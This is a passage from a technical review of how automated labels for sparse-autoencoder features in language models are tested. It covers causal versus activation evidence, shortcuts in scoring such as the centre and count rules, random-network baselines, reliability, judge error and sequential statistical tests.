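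Activation data also can't separate features that always fire together. Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of the second but doesn't depend on the first. A regression of the output on the first feature predicts that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. Guo and colleagues show that the error of such a regression is the sum of three terms. One comes from correlated parts of the state, as in this example. Another arises when the output responds nonlinearly. The third matters for ablation, where the size of the change and the model's sensitivity to it may vary together across prompts.

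Their main illustration is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. The researchers had selected 39 features for questions about countries and languages, using a statistic that measures feature importance from activation data. Ablating the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the model's internal state only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results closely. The researchers picked this prompt after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient to have selected better features, so the example only illustrates the problem.

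The broader evidence comes from thousands of single-feature ablations, on seven types of task for GPT-2 and Llama and nine for the two Gemma models. For each ablation, the researchers checked whether the gradient and a probe (a regression on activations) correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely.

| Correct direction | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
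|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |

The probe does worse than a coin toss because it reads only the last token of the prompt. It predicts no change for any feature that is inactive there, and each such prediction counts as wrong. The table therefore makes activation data look weaker than it is. Probes that averaged over all tokens almost never had this problem, but they still disagreed with the gradient about the direction of the effect for 16% to 54% of features. The gradient is also a poor guide to the size of the effect under strong steering. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's maximum activation, the effect per unit of steering differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features.

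### Labels from output effects and from weights

Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate labels from evidence about the output. One method requires no input text. It applies the output matrix to the feature's decoder direction and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turns the list into a label.

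Across features from four models, labels from top-activating texts better predicted when a feature fires, and labels from output effects usually better predicted the effects of steering, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all the evidence worked best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 the gain over the best single method was 6% to 10%. The one exception was on Llama neurons, where a method that writes several labels and keeps the one with the best simulation score was slightly better at predicting firing.

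Even the best labels left much of the output unexplained. For features from the residual stream, the running state passed from layer to layer, the judge matched the label to the right steered texts about 66% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For features from inside a layer, the best results were 45% to 50%.

The researchers compared by hand the input and output labels of 100 SAE features, which shows how often the missing premise holds. Both labels of each feature had passed the tests.

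| How the output label relates to the input label | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| More general | 23% |
| Different, but the two combine into one meaning | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

The assumption that each feature promotes what it detects is correct for two-fifths of these features and roughly correct for another quarter. One of the other features fires on political events and milestones but promotes words for days, weeks and months. The sample excluded features whose labels failed a test, so the assumption may well be less accurate for features in general.

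Evidence about a feature's effect on the output can also help find the inputs that activate it. Some SAE features seem dead because they never fire on the reference texts. Prompts built from the tokens these features promote or suppress, or from labels based on those tokens, activated 62% of the seemingly dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those from inside a layer.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features from their weights instead of from activating texts. They compare a feature's encoder weights with the model's representations of input tokens to predict which tokens will activate it. They then apply the output matrix to its decoder weights to predict which tokens it will promote.

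Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens resemble one another in both spelling and meaning and it strongly favours a small number of tokens. On the output side, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share on the output side rose from almost none in the early layers to over half in the last, while the share on the input side started high and fell to almost none. This agrees with the split that Arad and colleagues found between early and late layers. The percentages don't estimate how many features have an effect that a label could describe, because they depend on Liu and Deng's chosen cutoffs and the spelling rule would probably exclude a feature that promotes animal names such as "cat", "horse" and "eagle".

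To check these predictions, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features per layer, each on the text that activated it most. They measured how much the score of the feature's top token changed, before the model converts scores into probabilities. For comparison, they ablated a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. Liu and Deng compared the size of the changes but not their direction, so the results show that the feature affects the token's score but not that it raises the score.

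Other features mainly affect attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Some make their own token attend to a few specific others, and some attract attention from later tokens. A list of promoted words can't describe either effect. Ablating a feature of the first type changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a comparison feature, depending on the layer and model. For the second type, the median was 9 to 37 times as much.

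### Locality

Even if a feature is active whenever the model writes about war, it may not cause the model to do so. The locality criterion, borrowed from fuzzy rules, therefore requires that the effect a label names come mainly from the labelled feature, not from others active at the same time.

One way to measure this starts with a group G of active features that seem to promote the same thing, including the labelled feature f. Let D(f) be the drop in the named effect after ablating f alone, and D(G) the drop after ablating the whole group. Then

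locality = D(f) / D(G)

If ablating the group lowers the score for words about war by 2.0 and ablating the "war" feature alone lowers it by 1.6, locality is 0.8. If ablating the feature alone lowers it by only 0.1, locality is 0.05, and the effect described in the label comes mostly from other features. This ratio is part of the proposed adaptation, not an established score.

The ratio fails if features can replace one another. Suppose either of two features is enough to produce the effect. Ablating only one changes nothing, so both have a locality of 0, even though ablating both removes the effect. The tester should therefore also ablate f after the rest of the group and average the two drops, which in this example gives each feature half the credit.

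Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe three features in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, with labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of their decoder directions from the model's state did not damage a soup recipe or instructions for changing a tyre. Subtracting all three at the same setting left the sentences grammatical but replaced the ingredients and tools with placeholders. None of the labels suggests that the features matter for recipes.

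Subtracting three directions also moves the state almost twice as far as subtracting one, which alone might explain the damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore tried random directions that distorted the state by the same amount. A strict automatic check found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs after the joint subtraction and in 6 of 2,400 after the random ones, so the damage depends on the directions and not just on how far the state moves. Unlike ablation, however, subtracting a fixed amount at every token also changes the state where the features are inactive. The result is therefore better evidence of what this kind of steering does than of what the features do in normal use.

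An intervention can also produce the named effect along with many others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures these side effects in a toy model whose true features are known. It uses inputs on which only one true feature is active, ablates the matching SAE feature, and compares the drop in that true feature's output with the average change in the outputs of all the others. Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so a tester would have to check unrelated tasks, such as the recipe and the tyre instructions.

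### Does a faithful label have to predict effects?

One view is that a label only has to describe a feature's inputs. An engineer who uses a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm needs it to fire on harmful requests, whatever it does afterwards. A causal test would also reject accurate labels such as "primary". Fuzzy systems also support this view, because in a heater controller the word "cold" can fit its fuzzy set perfectly whatever the heater does when the room is cold.

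Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold that the concept a feature represents depends on its causal role, including its effect on the output. Huang and colleagues distinguish information a model encodes from information it uses. They argue that labels must pass an intervention test if people rely on them to find where a concept is stored. For example, a "deception" feature that fires on deceptive text can't explain why the model deceived someone if nothing later in the model uses that feature.

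The two sides disagree partly because a bare label such as "war" can mean either "fires on war" or "promotes war". The label "fires on texts about war" doesn't need causal support, so failed steering doesn't make it unfaithful. But when someone offers "war" as a guide to steering, or as part of an explanation of the model's answer, they are making a claim about the feature's effects, and activation data alone are not enough to support it.

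### Two-part labels

A label can avoid this ambiguity by describing both the input and the output, as in "fires on business competition, promotes words about war". Each description needs its own evidence. Purity and sensitivity test the input description, while ablation and steering tests, including FADE's causal measure, test the output description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have some evidence for keeping the two separate. The labels that did best on their steering test were the input and output labels joined together, and labels in which a language model had merged the two into one summary did worse.

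Describing a feature's effect on the output is hard because many features have no fixed effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature they studied from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of the output tokens changed. In all three SAE designs, the changes rarely pointed in one direction, as they would if a feature always promoted the same words. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some structure, but usually in several directions. Features linked to copying words or following rules in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

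A feature that helps a model copy earlier text promotes a different word in every prompt. In one copying task, for example, the prompt contains the random words "all berry enlarged" and later ends with "all berry", so the correct next word is "enlarged". The feature's label could still describe its effect on the output, such as "promotes the word that followed the same phrase earlier". Similarly, the conclusion of a rule in a first-order Takagi–Sugeno fuzzy system is a formula that uses the input values, not a fixed number. The evidence about copying is thin because Hoang and colleagues identified only four or five features for this task in each SAE.

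Effects can also change with the strength of steering. Without steering, Qwen3-1.7B included an AI disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer", the disclaimers disappeared at the highest setting. At half that setting, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced them, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering against a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B switched the output more cleanly, from disclaimers to a collective "we". "Promotes AI disclaimers" would be false for the Qwen feature at these settings, so the second half of a label should state the range of steering strengths tested.

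A label that lists contexts and strengths soon becomes long. A labeller can keep it short by naming an effect only if it recurs on new prompts and comes mainly from the labelled feature. If no effect meets both conditions, the second half of the label can read "no stable effect found", so readers at least know not to assume that the feature promotes what it detects.

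## What a high score proves

A high score supports a label only if a wrong label would probably have scored lower on the same test. The missing-labels and extra-labels tests check part of this, which is whether damaging a label changes its score under the formula. But if the test texts reveal the answer, a high score can come from something other than the label, even with a good formula. And even when the score does come from the label, the feature may reflect patterns in ordinary text rather than anything the model learned.

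### A rule that never reads the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 runs of fuzzing (the test with marked tokens) that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of a GPT-2 small SAE. Each run has 20 texts on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't. Neuronpedia cuts the firing texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, in 91.3% of them. The marked tokens therefore nearly always include the centre token in the firing texts and almost never in the other five.

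Chen compared the judges with two rules that ignore both the label and the words of the text. The first outputs yes if the centre token is marked. The second outputs no if the number of marks equals the number the program uses for silent texts.

| Source of the answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Centre rule | 0.979 |
| Count rule | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the label | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with the label | 0.812 |
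| All stored judges together | 0.838 |

Both rules would score the same if every label were nonsense. A judge could score 0.838 by reading the label, the marks or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Neuronpedia had stored the texts, activations and verdicts but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the scoring program's code. In a firing text, the program marks every token with at least 30% of the text's peak activation. In a silent text, it marks a fixed number of tokens at positions picked by a random number generator. The generator restarts from the same value, or seed, each time, so the marks land in the same places in every silent text. Chen had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used, and therefore which seed.

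A wrong seed would move the marks in silent texts without changing how many there are, so it would affect the centre rule's score but not the count rule's 0.969. If the program placed the marks in silent texts truly at random, the centre rule's expected score would be 0.880. Silent texts have 3.6 marks on average, so about a fifth of them would have one on the centre token, and the rule would get those wrong. At 0.880 the rule would still have a higher average than the judges, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance, so the count rule is the stronger evidence.

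Other scoring programs have different cues. In newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B, the peak can be anywhere in the text, and the centre rule scores only 0.552. The count rule scores 0.981 there, while the judges score 0.794. These runs cover only 12 features. Delphi, EleutherAI's current scoring program, always marks the same position in silent texts, and a rule that answers yes when that position is unmarked scores 0.978. The detection test in SAEBench shows texts without marks, so such rules can't be applied to it.

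### The most that marks alone can score

Chen also proves a limit on every rule that reads only the marks. Let s be whatever the rule reads, such as the number of marks. Let p₊(s) and p₋(s) be the probabilities of s in firing and silent texts, and g(s) the probability that the rule answers yes. Balanced accuracy is then

BA = ½ [Σ g(s) p₊(s) + 1 − Σ g(s) p₋(s)] = ½ [1 + Σ g(s) (p₊(s) − p₋(s))]

Because g(s) lies between 0 and 1, the last sum is largest when the rule answers yes exactly where p₊(s) exceeds p₋(s). The sum then adds up all the positive differences between the two distributions, which is their total variation distance, TV. Hence

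BA ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

and the best rule reaches this limit. Suppose half of the firing texts have one mark, 30% have two and 20% have four, while every silent text has four. The positive differences are 0.5 and 0.3, so TV is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. The rule "yes unless there are four marks" reaches it, because it gets 80% of the firing texts and all of the silent ones right.

If the marks have the same distribution in both kinds of text, TV is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. A test designer can therefore remove the cue by giving each silent text the marks of a randomly chosen firing text of the same length. Chen derived this repair but did not build a test with it.

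### The order of texts in OpenAI's data

The order of the texts in OpenAI's simulation data is another cue. For each GPT-2 XL neuron, the published file lists the five texts with the strongest activations first, then the other test texts. Chen took 400 neurons and predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for all other tokens. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

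GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this shortcut. Chen also thought of the rule only after seeing the data. But the result does show that a predictor can beat GPT-4 by knowing which texts contain strong activations, without knowing which tokens caused them. The correlation splits into two parts:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's mean, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' means. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value has η̂ = 1, so the within-text part of the score is zero and the score can't exceed η. For these neurons η averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's score. Chen recommends reporting the within-text part separately, since only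 that part measures whether the judge can find the right tokens.

### A test without the cues

To test whether a judge can succeed without these shortcuts, Chen cut 64-token windows from natural web text so that the activation peak could be anywhere in the window. The test used 49 features, nearly all with five windows where the feature fired and five random ones. The main judge was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a set of answers instead of generating text. For comparison, Chen also gave each judge shuffled labels, pairing each feature with another feature's label.

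| Predictor | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the true labels | 0.331 |
| Jev with shuffled labels | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the true labels | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with shuffled labels | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature, chosen from its true activations | 0.171 |
| True mean activation of each window | 0.166 |

Jev's score of 0.331 is much better evidence for the labels than the stored judges' 0.838, because Jev's score drops almost to zero when the labels are wrong. About 0.285 of it comes from predictions within windows. Llama also uses the labels, but its score isn't clearly better than the score of the position rule that uses each feature's activations.

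### Whether the shortcuts change the results

A judge may ignore a shortcut. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at the stored texts on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three judges. The judges accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 texts where the feature fired but the centre was unmarked, and rejected all five where the feature was silent but the centre was marked. So they rarely followed the centre rule, though 16 texts is a small sample. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to do slightly better on features where the count rule did better (rank correlations of about 0.3).

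Chen also found no evidence that the position cue changes which features score best. Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's centred texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on natural windows, and 0.51 with the scores of a rule that always predicts the centre. Chen had planned in advance to report harm to the ranking only if the second correlation was clearly higher than the first. This test would miss mild reordering, since on artificial data it detected harm only once the position cue had a weight of 0.6 in the scores.

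Jev averaged 0.478 on the centred texts and 0.331 on natural windows, although the two sets also differed in length and in the share of texts on which the feature fired. Comparing scores from different pipelines is therefore risky, even if each pipeline ranks features correctly.

Judges trained on centred texts are at greater risk of producing misleading scores. Chen trained a small network on these texts to predict which tokens a feature fires on, given the feature's label and a text. It scored 0.526 on new features, but the same network trained without labels scored 0.438. The version with labels fell to 0.193 on natural windows.

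### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A judge may read a label correctly even though the feature reveals little about the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. One version had entirely new random weights. Another kept only the trained vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. A third was the model before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

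Llama 3.1 70B wrote and judged labels for 100 features per SAE. The fuzzing scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Labels can therefore get a high average score even when the network has learned nothing about language.

A random network still turns each word into a characteristic pattern of numbers, and an SAE can learn a feature for that pattern. In the published samples from random networks, one feature's top examples all contain "papers", another's "trainers" and another's "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature depends on one token with the entropy

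H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. H is 0 for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. It stayed low in the random networks but rose in the later layers of the trained ones. Only the trained networks had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels.

Labels from a random network can sound as abstract as those from a trained one. One such label describes nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but the feature's top examples include "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions", so it probably just fires on the token "Stark".

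In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, critics replied that single-token features explain the result, because "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of label to score. They quoted a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE learned many single-token features, but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. One commenter bet that the features of real models are much better and blamed the evaluation method for the result.

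Heap and colleagues don't dispute most of this. They say that SAEs may well capture more in trained models, and claim only that average label scores don't show it. The result matters less for a single label, because "the word papers" can be a faithful label for a feature of a random network. The experiment undermines the inference that an SAE whose features have good labels has found what the model learned.

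### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. Their main tests used a layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
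- In the soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stay random, and training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

GPT-4o mini wrote labels for 200 features per SAE and judged each label on 50 texts where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't. The main accuracy figure, from a single run, was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. The baselines also scored close to the fully trained SAEs on finding single features that track a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

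These headline figures are for the best baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. Both decoder baselines also train the encoder, which determines when a feature fires.

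Scores dropped for the frozen-encoder SAE, the most relevant baseline for labels, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for features with random encoder directions, and it fits the finding of Bolukbasi and colleagues that people see patterns in the top examples of random directions. But the drop shows that label scores can partly distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones.

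Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. They also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features that differed in how often they occurred. Three of the four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of the features while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

A label's score is also weak evidence of whether another SAE would contain the same feature. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the largest run rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Label scores didn't rise steadily with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less.

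### Scoring the same features again

A score should also stay roughly the same if a researcher repeats the test. van der Ben and colleagues varied one choice at a time for about 250 features and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features comes from scoring the same feature under different conditions. A value of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. These are the results for Pythia-160M, a small model:

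| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | FADE's purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of firing texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and detection scores stay about the same when someone rewords the label, as they should, but they are much less stable when the test uses different texts. Across four collections, the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. When new texts were drawn from the same collection, the ten best features by simulation, detection or purity overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, or less.

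Some dependence on the collection is legitimate, because a feature for legal language may hardly fire on computer code. But the ten features that scored best by simulation also did not match between two collections of general web text, where a difference in subject matter is a weak explanation.

The choice of pipeline affected scores more than SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and SAE design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test with several draws. They suggest treating scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the best features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts.

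A low ICC can mean that the scores are imprecise, or that the features are nearly equally good, which leaves little variance between them. Some tests do better. For Jev, with the labels held fixed, Chen estimated reliabilities of 0.93 on centred texts and 0.89 on natural windows. Choosing between labels for one feature was harder. When Chen split a feature's test texts in half, the two halves gave different best labels 25% to 31% of the time.

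### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test a feature without using a label, to separate bad features from bad labels. They adapt the older intruder test for words by asking a person or a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts. Four of the texts activate the feature about equally strongly, and the other activates different features but not this one. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

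The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. A feature can therefore have a recognisable pattern before anyone tries to describe it.

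Running an intruder test alongside a label test helps locate a fault. If judges find the intruder easily but the label scores badly, the feature has a pattern that the label misses, and rewriting the label should help. If both scores are low, the feature probably has no clear pattern. A low intruder score with a high label score suggests either a shortcut in the label test or a feature with several triggers. For example, four texts that activate a feature labelled "chess or public holidays" may look unrelated even though the label fits them all.

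The intruder test is also limited, because it shows that the firing texts have something in common but not that the feature fires whenever that common element is present. A feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello" would probably pass, and readers might still call it "Tom". A solver could also spot the intruder by its marks, since Paulo and Belrose mark random tokens in it, though they match the usual number of marks.

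### Judge error

Every score that uses a judge measures the judge as well as the label. Suppose the judge accepts a share t of the texts that truly fit a label and wrongly accepts a share f of those that don't. If the true purity is p, the measured purity is

measured purity = t p + f (1 − p)

Suppose the judge accepts a fraction t = 0.9 of the examples that fit a label and f = 0.2 of those that don't. A true purity of 0.6 then appears as 0.62, but a true purity of 0.2 appears as 0.34. A perfectly faithful label would get a balanced accuracy of only ½ × (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85 from this judge. If people check a sample of the judge's answers to estimate t and f, we can correct the result with p = (measured purity − f)/(t − f). The error rates probably differ between labels, because "the word 'forever'" is easier to judge than "sarcasm", so using one pair of rates for a whole dictionary gives only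 a rough correction.

Paulo and Belrose compared model judges with people on the intruder task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 56 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although people usually found the features easier to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that most of the features were meaningless. On a smaller set of features, the two people's scores were also imperfectly correlated, at 0.87, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. These correlations measure agreement about which features are interpretable, not how often a judge is right about a single text, and current models may make fewer mistakes.

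### Statistical tests of a label

Even with a perfect judge, a score from a finite set of texts is an estimate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should report uncertainty with every result and compare each result with explicit null models, such as randomised networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which an analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found apparent activity in a dead fish.

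Labelling has the same problem, because a labeller who tries many candidates and keeps the best will partly select for luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves guarantees for a neuron's label that account for this. If the allowed probability of error is δ and there are |C| candidate concepts, each candidate must meet the stricter level δ/|C|. For a score that is a share of n independent texts, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) then gives a margin of error of

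√(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n))

With 200 texts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.10 for a single candidate and 0.16 for the best of 1,000. The guarantee applies to texts like those in the test, so it doesn't help if the test texts contain a shortcut.

Testers also like to look at results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who checks often enough will eventually see a significant result by chance. Anytime-valid tests remain correct no matter when the tester stops. In these tests, the tester makes a series of bets against a hypothesis, starting with a wealth of 1 and choosing each bet so that wealth can't grow on average if the hypothesis is true. According to *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), a tester who rejects the hypothesis once wealth reaches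 1/α will wrongly reject a true one with probability at most α.

Applying this to labels is part of the proposed adaptation, not established practice. Suppose the hypothesis is that a feature fires on at least 80% of the texts that fit its label. A language model writes texts from the label one at a time. The tester multiplies wealth by 3 when the feature is silent and by 0.5 when it fires. If sensitivity is exactly 0.8, the average factor is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and if it is higher, the average is below 1. For the currency feature, a test of "names of currencies" might go like this:

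| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | silent | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Wealth | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 40.5 |

With α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the tester can reject the label after five texts. The tester therefore needs few texts to find bad labels and can use more on doubtful cases.

Testing a whole dictionary requires a higher threshold. If all 16,384 labels in a dictionary had a sensitivity of exactly 0.8, the tester could wrongly reject as many as 819 of them at α = 0.05. Multiplying the threshold by the number of labels keeps the chance of any wrong rejection below 5%, but rejecting a label then takes at least twelve silent texts in a row instead of three.

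The test's conclusion applies only to the kind of text that the generator produces. A tester who concentrates on likely counterexamples has to correct for choosing them more often. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) develops such a correction for selecting the questions used to evaluate a model. If the selection rule makes some questions very unlikely to be chosen, only small bets remain valid, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

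### Controls for a reported score

Four controls address the main ways in which a score can be high without showing what its readers assume.

| Control | How to run it | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Score each feature with another feature's label | The judge would have given similar answers for any label |
| Best explanation-free baseline | Run rules that read only positions, marks or text order on the same items | The construction of the test gives the answers away |
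| Held-out natural text | Use texts the labeller never saw, cut at random positions | The label fits only the examples behind it |
| Random-model comparison | Repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights | The feature reflects patterns in text that need no learning |

Shuffled labels are an easy control to beat if they come from unrelated features, because a label about cooking will obviously fail on a feature for legal language. A label from a feature that fires on similar texts is a harder control and also reveals collisions. Researchers should choose the explanation-free rules before seeing the results, since the best of many rules will look good partly by luck.

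Researchers who test a label on held-out text need to check that their software keeps that text from the labeller. Chen found that Delphi draws the labeller's examples and the test texts with the same random seed, so the labeller had already seen 10 of the 50 texts in each test on which the feature fired. Researchers who compute activations on new text also need to include the special token that marks the start of a text. Without it, Chen's activations for Neuronpedia's texts had a median correlation of 0.08 with the stored values, compared with 0.98 when it was included.

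The random-model comparison tests a whole dictionary, not a single label, because a feature in the trained model has no counterpart in the random one. The comparison is most informative for features that fire on many different tokens, which is where Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ. Chen's natural-window test used shuffled labels, explanation-free rules and newly cut text, but no random model. Its results are good evidence that the labels describe when the features fire, but not that GPT-2 learned those features.
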